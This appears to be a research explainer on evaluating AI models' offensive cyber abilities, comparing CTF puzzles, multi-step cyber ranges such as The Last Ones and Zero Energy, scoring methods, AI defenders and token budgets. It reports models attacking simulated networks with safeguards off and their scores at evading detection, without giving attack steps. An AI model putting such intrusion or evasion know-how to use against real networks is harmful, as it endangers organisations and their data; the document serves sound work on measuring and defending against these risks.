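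Irregular demonstrates the system on a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving from one machine to another, scores 3.4. A later step, collecting data from the second machine, scores 0.8. Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so Irregular combines the step scores s₁ to sₙ with exponentials and adds an amount for the difficulty of planning the whole operation:

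total = planning/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest step largely determines a scenario's total. If a scenario has nine steps rated 1.0 and one rated 4.0, its total, leaving out planning, is ln(9e + e⁴ − 9), or about 4.2, while the hard step alone would score 4.0. A model that completed only the nine easy steps would get 90% on a step count, despite failing the step that made the scenario difficult.

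The lowest rungs of ExploitBench have the same problem. Nearly every model reached the flawed code on nearly every attempt, and Lee and Brumley regard this as a floor rather than an achievement, because the model is shown the repair and only needs to read it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the ladder when CAISI tested it but ran its own code on none of the 41 flaws, so the score doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to a working attack. The strongest models ran their own code on 20 of the flaws on average.

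Weighting the steps by difficulty helps, but it depends on accurate difficulty ratings. SOLVE+ uses difficulty for humans, but AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. A step's difficulty can also be a poor guide to its importance, since the rest of the attack may depend on an easy step.

Partial scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the model is. ExploitBench gives credit only for work that the model submits, and some models stopped early or did not submit unfinished work. Lee and Brumley ran a second version in which a program reminded the model to submit what it had and keep going. The number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, as technical failures cut more of its attempts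 short. Neither model used any of the flaws to run its own code in either version.

Partial credit can also reward pieces that don't fit together. In ExploitBench, a capability counts for the rest of the attempt once the model has demonstrated it, and the main results combine the capabilities from three attempts. A model can therefore get credit for several parts of an exploit without ever making them work together. Lee and Brumley allow this so that models can develop each part separately, which is sensible for measuring skill, but a real attacker would still have to combine the parts.

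### When the model takes another route

The 32 steps of The Last Ones follow an attack path built into the test. If a model finds a shortcut from step 5 to step 20, giving it credit for the skipped steps exaggerates how much it did, but withholding that credit scores an efficient attack lower than a slow one that reaches the same point.

AgentCyberRange counts the machines an agent controls, so the agent's route matters less. But in its separate set of web application tasks, agents earn credit only for flaws on a reference list. During the tests, agents found real flaws that weren't on the list, including previously unknown ones in popular software, and got no credit for them. Using a fixed list makes it easier to compare agents on the same flaws, but the score can miss some of the most worrying results.

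Designers can't list the steps along an attack route they haven't planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this situation in Zero Energy, a harder range where the models found ways through that nobody had deliberately put there.

### How bad is half an attack?

An unfinished attack sometimes does no harm, but a step count would still record progress. For example, an intruder who maps a network and then gives up has learned something about it, though the organisation may lose nothing.

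In other cases, the damage comes early. In the APT29 exercise, the attackers steal whatever they can reach soon after the break-in, and only then decide whether the victim is worth more effort. A binary score based on the final goal would record an attempt that stopped after this first theft as a failure, even though the victim had already lost data.

Unfinished work can also be useful to whoever comes next. RAND observed one AI model building on a different model's progress in the same target, which saved time and money. A person could similarly take over from a model. Irregular suggests using the step-by-step ratings as a guide to uplift, since a model that can complete a step rated at expert level gives that ability to an operator who lacks it. A model that fails one step out of ten may be nearly as useful as one that completes all ten if the operator can do the missing step without help,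 but it may be of very little use if that is the step the operator needed the model for.

A tester therefore has to know what the attacker had gained when the run stopped to judge how serious a partial result is. AgentCyberRange comes fairly close to measuring this because it scores control of machines, which is a real gain, while completing step 11 may not be. But a machine that holds customer records counts the same as one that holds nothing of value, so two agents with equal scores could have done very different amounts of damage.

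## What happens when the same models take both kinds of test?

Models mostly rank in the same order on puzzles and attack scenarios, with newer and stronger models ahead on both. But models with similar puzzle scores sometimes complete very different numbers of scenarios. Scenarios may require a separate skill, sustained planning. They may also just be harder, since a hard test separates models that score about the same on an easy one. If difficulty is the whole explanation, testers could save a lot of money by replacing cyber ranges with very hard puzzles.

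### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, AISI gave both kinds of test to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the models looked about equal. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at expert-level puzzles and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. On The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview finished 3. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start, since Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a similar model. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic did not need to limit Mythos Preview to a small group.

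The numbers were too noisy to support much of this. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 gives AISI's pre-release results, which had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on the expert puzzles and included only one completed run of The Last Ones out of 10. That count later rose to two, and by May AISI was reporting three, a bigger change than the gap between the two models.

The comparison also used an old version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version, a snapshot that Anthropic had used internally, from the stronger "April" version that went to the organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Despite the label, AISI's April report covered the early version. AISI later got access to the April version, and reported in May that it had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The April version also finished Cooling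 Tower, which GPT-5.5 never did. People who called the models level were right about the early version, but Glasswing's members had the stronger one.

Even 6 out of 10 against 3 out of 10 is weak evidence by itself. If both models had a 45% chance of finishing each run, their results would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. ExploitBench separated them much more clearly, since only Mythos Preview managed to run its own code. But ExploitBench tests a single skill at a very high level of difficulty, so it isn't a scenario the way a range is. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage scenarios, the models were close again, at 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 26% for GPT-5.5. For this pair, difficulty seems to have mattered more than whether the test was a puzzle or a scenario.

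### Putting every test on one scale

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines roughly fifteen benchmarks into a single score for each model. Three of the benchmarks are sets of ranges or scenarios. Most of the rest are puzzles or tests of exploiting software flaws, and only one focuses on defence.

The method is a modified form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models on general ability. Indices like this borrow from the statistics of school exams, where pupils sit different papers and the examiners still want to compare them. Each model gets an ability θ, and each benchmark gets a difficulty b and a slope a. The statistician then looks for the values that best reproduce the published scores, using a curve such as

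expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap to link the results. The curve also shows how models of different ability can get similar scores on a nearly saturated test. With a slope of 1, models with abilities of 3 and 4 should score 95% and 98% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, but 38% and 62% on one of difficulty 3.5.

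Published scores are hard to combine. Epoch AI mostly used success rates for single attempts, but OpenAI's puzzle results allow twelve attempts, and many of AISI's numbers had to be read off charts. The index also leaves out Mythos Preview's completions of Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't reported an average number of steps.

Measured against a straight trend line since early 2025, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The models came out within weeks of each other, so the gap between them is roughly four months of progress at the earlier pace. The intervals overlap, and the size of the gap is quite uncertain. (The order is firmer than the overlap suggests, since an error in the trend line would shift both models in the same direction.)

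A single index can't show whether puzzles and scenarios measure the same ability, because the calculation assumes each model has only one. A model that is excellent at exploiting flaws but poor at planning would score somewhere in the middle, and so would a model with the opposite strengths. The difference would be visible only in how badly the curve predicted their scores on particular benchmarks. If most of the benchmarks involve exploiting flaws, the index mainly ranks models on that skill. Epoch AI acknowledges this and treats the jump as evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws. It found the evidence much less clear on whether the model was better at finding them, so its own analysis has to treat the two as separate abilities.

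### Scenario scores beside puzzle scores

A CyScenarioBench score is the share of runs in which a model completes the whole scenario. Epoch AI compiled the scores for Anthropic's models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark from the developers' reports. OpenAI reports the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

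| Model | CyScenarioBench | AISI expert puzzles | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | – | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | 68.6% (early version) | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 71.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | – | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 52.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | – | – |
| Muse Spark | 0% | – | – |

Models that appear in more than one column rank in the same order in each, apart from the near tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but the gaps between them vary widely. GPT-5.5 did about 1.4 times as well as GPT-5.4 on expert puzzles and almost three times as well on CyScenarioBench. Easier puzzles may not show a difference between models at all. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, yet Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored zero on CyScenarioBench, so it can't be used to rank them.

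CyScenarioBench scores from different labs may not be comparable. Irregular told Epoch AI that they were, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from later in 2026, notes that each lab's scores are based on unique tasks. It reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a gap that may be partly due to the different tasks. Scores within one lab are safer to compare. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 scored 61.7%, 67.6% and 76.3%, and they ranked in the same order on CVE Rediscovery, a test that uses known software flaws.

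The most direct comparison comes from Irregular, which has given several OpenAI models both its scenarios and its "atomic" challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the atomic challenges as private, self-contained tests of a foundational skill, so they closely resemble CTF puzzles. The scores below come from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and from Irregular's reports on the other models, including *Model Evaluation* for GPT-5.2-Codex and *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

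| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | – | None completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

The chance of failing at each step could almost fully explain why GPT-5.2-Codex appears to have the separate skills but be unable to combine them. A chain of 16 steps that each succeed 92% of the time will finish 26% of the time. At 80% per step, it will finish less than 3% of the time, and a tester would probably see no completions.

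The same arithmetic does not work for GPT-6 Astra, which solved every network and exploitation challenge on every attempt but failed 41% of its scenario runs. Either the scenarios contain steps harder than those challenges, or the model performs worse when it has to carry out several steps in sequence.

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scenario success doubled while evasion stayed flat. Small changes in this table mean little, because Sol scored up to six points lower when Irregular retested it alongside Astra, but evasion clearly did not rise with the other scores. This is evidence that even the puzzles don't all measure a single hacking ability. It also suggests that a model can get much better at these scenarios without getting better at avoiding detection.

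Scenario sets also differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's internal ranges, or 93%, but scored 26% on CyScenarioBench. Scoring explains part of the gap, because OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. But GPT-5.5 solved only 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios even once, so the internal ranges must also be easier. GPT-5.5 does better on those ranges than on Irregular's evasion puzzles, which shows that scenarios aren't always harder than puzzles.

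### CAIBench

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared models on knowledge questions, puzzles, ranges and attack-and-defence contests. They work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company whose models, alias0 and alias1, were among those tested. CyberMetric is a multiple-choice test of security knowledge.

| Model | CyberMetric | Cybench | Ranges |
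|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% | – |

The result for knowledge tests is the most convincing. The models scored almost the same on 4,500 knowledge questions, but the best solved about three times as many Cybench puzzles as the worst. Knowledge tests of this kind are nearly useless for telling which of these models can hack.

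The comparison between puzzles and ranges is much less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 18 points on Cybench and lost to it by 10 points on the ranges. This reversal is weak evidence that the two tests measure separate skills, because there were only ten ranges and GPT-5 led by one. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also ran a different agent program on the ranges than on the puzzles, and they took the ranges from public collections, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. All four models that took both tests did better on the ranges than on Cybench, so the ranges were probably easier.

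In the 20-minute attack-and-defence matches, each side had one agent attacking and another defending. Across ten machines, alias1 won two matches against GPT-5, tied four and lost four. Against Claude Sonnet 4 it won three, tied five and lost two. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe results like these as success rates of 20 to 40%, and contrast them with about 70% on knowledge questions. But a win rate depends on the opponent, and two teams that defended perfectly would tie every match and have a success rate of zero.

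Alias Robotics also wrote the contest machines and the agent software that ran its model. Its headline claim is that alias1 scored over 2.6 times as much as the next best agent, but this compares alias1's best scores from four matches with each rival's scores from one. On the two easiest machines, alias1 averaged 69.6% of the points across the matches, against 42.6% for the best rivals. That may be a real advantage, but it isn't evidence about how models rank in general.

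### A separate skill, or a harder test?

Irregular argues that scenarios measure a distinct skill it calls orchestration, which means combining many techniques and decisions over a long operation and changing the plan as new information arrives. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse when a task required keeping a long line of reasoning consistent or making quick decisions. GLM-5.2's results also provide some support, since it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's puzzles but fell behind it partway through The Last Ones.

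Most of the other evidence fits either explanation. Models would score high on puzzles and low on scenarios if planning were a separate weakness, but also if scenarios were just harder. Agreement between the rankings doesn't show which explanation is right either. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its hacking skill to general improvement. If general improvement raises every skill, puzzle and scenario scores will rise together from one generation to the next even if the skills are separate, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age.

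Tasks other than scenarios can also require planning. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for flaws in widely used software over several days and found that the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work. This is a failure of sustained planning on a task that didn't involve moving through a network.

On present evidence, difficulty explains more of the results than a separate planning skill does. The best support for a separate skill comes from one model, GLM-5.2, on one range.

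A tester could check this directly by turning each stage of a scenario into a separate puzzle and giving the model everything it would have gathered by that point. If a model passes each of ten stages 95% of the time, it should finish the whole scenario about 60% of the time. If it finishes only 30% of full runs, that would suggest it has trouble carrying the attack from one stage to the next, provided it had the same chances to retry in both versions.

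Another useful experiment would vary length and difficulty separately, using long scenarios made of easy steps and short but very hard puzzles. If one model reliably did better on the long, easy tasks and another on the short, hard ones, no single scale could rank the two correctly for both kinds of task. It would also help to test whether, among many models of similar general ability, success on Irregular's scenarios predicts success on AISI's ranges better than puzzle scores do.

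This takes more runs than testers usually do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, a tester needs about 40 attempts per model, and AISI normally reports ten. At $85 per full-length run, 40 attempts would cost about $3,400. The shortage of ranges is a bigger obstacle, because 40 attempts at The Last Ones would still test a model on only one network, and AISI had only two ranges in May 2026.

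## How close do the most realistic tests come to a defended network?

After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack path. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. But no security team was defending the network, and attacking models usually did much worse in published experiments that added defenders to ranges.

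### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, the network follows many standard defensive practices. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

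AISI tested three OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The news site Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that a technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

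Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that building a network is a different task from breaking into one, so the comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

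Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, even on this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row. A bigger limitation is that all the runs were on one network, so they don't show how the model would do against a network with a different design.

AISI also reported that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about it, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

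### Why it matters that nobody planted a path

Planting a path lets testers be sure that the range is solvable and give partial credit along the way. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, which advertises the firm's standard product, offers ranges with "known completion paths" and comparisons with how often people complete them.

The standard objection is that a real network, unlike a range with a planted path, may have no usable route at all. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of two probabilities:

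p(success) = p(a usable route exists) × p(the model finds and follows it | one exists)

When a test range has a planted attack path, the probability that a path exists is 1. In real networks it may be lower. Suppose a model can find and follow a path in 60% of the networks that have one, but only half of the companies it might attack have one. The model would score 60% on ranges with planted paths and succeed against 30% of the companies.

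Zero Energy is less open to this objection than earlier ranges were because its designers tried not to leave a route. The two models found one anyway, which is evidence about both probabilities. It shows that a network can have a usable route even after experts have worked to secure it, and that the models could find a route that nobody had deliberately left. But this is only one network, so we can't conclude that most well-secured companies have such a route.

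Removing the planted path also makes failures harder to interpret. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't have told whether the model failed because it was too weak or because the network was secure. The Astra models succeeded, which shows that there was a route and that Sol missed it.

It is still unclear how much planted paths raised scores on earlier ranges. Zero Energy has no planted path, but it also differs from The Last Ones in its layout and security controls, and AISI can't say exactly how much harder it is. A tester could measure the effect of a planted path by building two copies of the same network, planting a path in only one, and running the same models on both.

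Irregular's tests against commercial products, called FrontierCyber, have no planted flaws either. Irregular reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much worse here than on Zero Energy. One possible reason is that a network contains many systems and an attacker may need to find a way through only some of them, whereas each FrontierCyber challenge sets a particular goal against a particular product. Sol shows the opposite pattern, since it solved some FrontierCyber challenges but never got through Zero Energy. So a model can sometimes find an unplanted weakness in one product and still be unable to take over a whole network. (Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide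 to what models find hard.)

### How Zero Energy differs from a live company

Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company help the attacker, some hinder it, and several do both.

| Difference from a live company | How it makes the test easier | How it makes the test harder |
|---|---|---|
| No security team responding | Nobody investigates alarms or shuts the intruder out | – |
| Smaller network | There is less to search | There are fewer possible routes |
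| No cloud systems | The model has fewer kinds of system to understand | Weaknesses in cloud systems are unavailable |
| No real users | No employee notices anything odd, and there is less clutter to sort through | No employee makes a mistake the model can exploit |
| Access to internal systems at the start | The model can skip much of the work of breaking in | – |
| No login credentials | – | Real intruders often start with a stolen account |
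| No internet access | – | The model can't look things up or download tools |

The most important difference is the lack of a security team, which makes the test easier. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but as Thesis9 explains, the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access once people started responding, or cause real damage on a live network.

It is harder to tell whether the network's small size helps or hinders the models overall. Searching a large network can take a lot of effort. When Liu and colleagues tested agents on networks full of decoy machines, GPT-5.5 did considerably better with hints about where to look. Larger networks also seemed harder in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attacking agent on eight networks from MHBench, a public collection of simulated networks. The agent solved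 all the small and medium-sized networks but captured only 67 of the 164 flags (41%) across all eight. It had an hour for each network, so it may have run out of time on the larger ones.

Size is not always a serious obstacle, though. In a test cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating agents, outperformed nine of the ten human participants on a university network of about 8,000 machines. A large organisation also has more old, forgotten or badly configured machines, any of which might give an attacker a way in. Zero Energy's size could therefore have made it easier or harder to attack than a typical company.

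The absence of real users and cloud systems also makes the tests harder in some ways and easier in others. Many real intrusions begin when an employee falls for a trick or reuses a password, and the models had no employees to exploit. But there was also nobody to report a strange message or a computer behaving oddly. The tests also lacked the everyday activity that can hide an intruder, though this mattered little because nobody was watching for one.

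Because of a misconfiguration, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no usernames or passwords. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. This was easier than attacking from outside, but the test can still be compared with The Last Ones, where models also start inside the network. The mistake is also a little realistic, since real companies misconfigure their networks, and this one happened in a network that experts had spent months trying to secure.

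### A floor, not a ceiling

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that it shows the least the models can do in that environment and that their full abilities probably go further. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so only their time and cost distinguished them. The range was saturated for these models the first time AISI used it. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

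This reading is right about ability under the test's conditions, but the result doesn't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies. A security team might stop an attack that a model could complete if left alone, so a model that succeeds in 100% of attempts on Zero Energy could succeed much less often against companies that respond quickly.

The distinction affects how to interpret OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest cyber category, if the model can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-secured, critical real-world systems. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-secured targets, given only a general goal.

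AISI says its results support the Critical rating. The relevant criterion is the second, and the support is substantial because the models worked out their own route through a well-secured network. But they didn't have to break in from outside, so the test left out part of a complete attack. Zero Energy was also well secured only in that its systems were carefully set up. If "well-secured" includes having people who watch the network and respond, the result is much weaker evidence for the rating.

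AISI plans to separate two of these questions in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold inside it. If a model succeeds in nearly all the runs from inside but few of those from outside, the outer defences are the main obstacle. If it does equally well from both, breaking in adds little difficulty. The existing results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Testers would still have to add defenders to find out what happens when someone responds to the attack.

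### Adding defenders to a range

AISI was including defensive tools in its ranges by early 2025, according to Ghanem. Monitoring tools can show whether a model would have set off an alarm. To test whether the attack would have failed, the range also needs someone or something to respond to the alarm.

Researchers were running contests between automated attackers and defenders long before language models could hack. The American defence research agency DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs competed on a purpose-built network to find flaws in software and repair their own software. Later researchers trained attackers and defenders against each other by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one project, training the two together produced defenders that held up better against sophisticated attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues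 argue that the results don't carry over well to real networks, because the programs chose from a fixed set of actions in simplified simulations with at most tens of machines.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to do the same thing with language models on more realistic networks. They first ran an attacking agent alone on a network, with a starting point and some objectives but no script. Then they ran it on the same network while a second agent defended, so that they could attribute a change in the attacker's success to the defender.

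They tried three ways of deploying the defence on MHBench:

- a single agent on one machine that sits on an important route through the network
- a separate agent on every machine, with no coordination between them
- a single agent with full administrative control of every machine

During the attack, the defenders could secure the machines, watch for intrusions and respond to them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies training exercises to armies, governments and businesses. These exercises are not public, so the models are less likely to have seen solutions. The table below gives the main comparisons, with the MHBench rows showing the most effective defence.

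| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines |

In the company exercise, the attacker took over 45% fewer machines and progressed a third as fast when there was a defender. This is the only one of the four exercises in which the attacker still achieved a substantial part of its goal, and it is probably the most relevant to ordinary businesses.

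### What the defenders did

The before-and-after design provides fairly convincing evidence that the defenders made a difference, but it is less clear how. A defender can fix weaknesses before the attacker reaches them, or it can detect an intruder and remove it. On MHBench, the defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 finished its first round of securing machines in 4 to 15 minutes, so some attacks may have failed because the weaknesses were already fixed, without the defender detecting an intruder.

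That would still be a successful defence, but a company may not be able to copy it. Security teams can rarely change every machine within minutes, because a hasty change can interrupt the business, and many don't have full control of every system. A defender with those powers on a simulated network has a large advantage over most real defenders.

MHBench's one-hour sessions could also exaggerate the defender's effect, because delaying the attacker past the hour would produce the same result as stopping it permanently. An hour is short for this kind of work, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. A time limit can't explain the result of the military exercise, though, because the CYBER RANGES sessions had none and the attacker still took over nothing.

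A smaller model, alias2-mini, defended as well as Opus 4.6 on MHBench and in the military exercise, even though it was a very poor attacker. It captured no flags on MHBench and one of 27 on another network. Security measures already in place helped the defence in the exercise. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini for customers to run on their own computers.

In the company exercise, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left alone. But it failed to change the compromised passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. A range that recorded only whether the defender noticed the attack would have ranked alias2-mini above Opus 4.6.

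Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, which employs several of the other researchers, could both profit if testers decided that ordinary ranges were out of date. This is a reason for independent teams to repeat the experiments, especially since the clearest results come from only four networks.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain difficult, because advances in AI will help both sides. If so, attackers could keep scoring 50% for years while becoming far more dangerous to companies without an AI defender, and the scores would not show it. Testers can avoid this by running every new attacker against the same version of the defender, though that range would eventually become too easy as well.

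### Do models succeed when someone is defending?

Defenders sometimes stop AI attackers, but the evidence covers few networks and mostly concerns AI defenders. The company exercise shows that an attacking model can make considerable progress against a capable defender, while the other three main comparisons show that a defender can stop one completely. In an earlier study cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Balassone and colleagues had language models attack and defend at the same time in CTF contests. They found no statistically significant difference between the models' performance in attack and defense. This is some evidence against AI automatically giving attackers an advantage, though the study was small and could easily have missed a real difference.

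These experiments also give little evidence about the strongest attackers of late 2026. Opus 4.6, the leading model that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used for defence, is several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra and never finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests. A newer attacker might get past it, though upgrading the defender might prevent that. The Zero Energy results don't show which would happen because nobody was defending.

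GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy but scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, which suggests that it is much less reliable when it has to avoid being noticed. That could matter a great deal in an attack that takes many hours.

If a security team has the same chance, d, of detecting and stopping an intruder in every hour of an attack, the intruder's chance of finishing an attack that takes t hours is (1 − d)^t. This calculation assumes that the attack takes as long as the model's median solve on Zero Energy.

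| Chance of being stopped each hour | GPT-6 Astra finishes (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes (15.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 42% | 73% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |

These hourly chances of detection are invented, and a real attacker could work more slowly to attract less attention, or do serious damage before it finished. But even a modest hourly chance would greatly reduce a perfect score. It would also expose a difference between the two models that their success rates on Zero Energy don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra finishes in little more than a third of the time the other model takes, which only saves money on an undefended network but would give a security team far fewer hours to catch it.

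## How much does a score depend on the conditions of the test?

In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. When it let them use 20 times as many tokens, its estimate rose to about 14 hours. Testers also decide how many attempts to count, whether to leave a model's safeguards on and whether to give it internet access, and each choice can change the score. A low score can result from a weak model or from weak elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's full ability.

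### How much does a larger token budget help?

An agent uses tokens for everything it reads and writes, including its own reasoning. Until late 2025, testers had little reason to raise the token limit, because most models got stuck early and more tokens only added to the cost.

AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true by running some of their private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condensed the earlier parts of long attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Older models also improved, but by less.

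Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take 200 million.

The runs were still cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. Testing is expensive mainly because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each. A criminal group with one target could easily afford 50 million tokens, so a test with a small token budget may badly underestimate what the group could do.

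Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, the cost per success is $50. This figure is very high when the token budget is too small for anything to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the budget that minimizes it, to avoid overspending. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but an intelligence agency might be willing to pay ten times the minimum to get into a network it particularly wanted.

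The experiment had too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. But *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success on Cybench rises with spending, though far from uniformly. It estimated this by checking which completed attempts would still have succeeded under a lower limit. This may slightly underestimate success with small budgets, since a model told it had few tokens might have worked differently. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, extra spending made no meaningful difference. If that is true of defensive work in general, tests with small budgets will underestimate attackers more than defenders.

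METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sensibly suggests that a raw score is fine if the budget was reasonable and spending more barely changes the score, but that the measure has to account for spending if spending more raises the score a lot.

### Why AISI uses two very different limits

AISI allows models 2.5 million tokens per task on the short tasks it uses to track progress, but up to 100 million per attempt on its ranges. It uses the short tasks to estimate a model's cyber time horizon, meaning how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

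AISI deliberately sets the limit low so that models fail some tasks. It needs those failures to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon for them. Keeping the limit the same also lets AISI compare new models with old ones.

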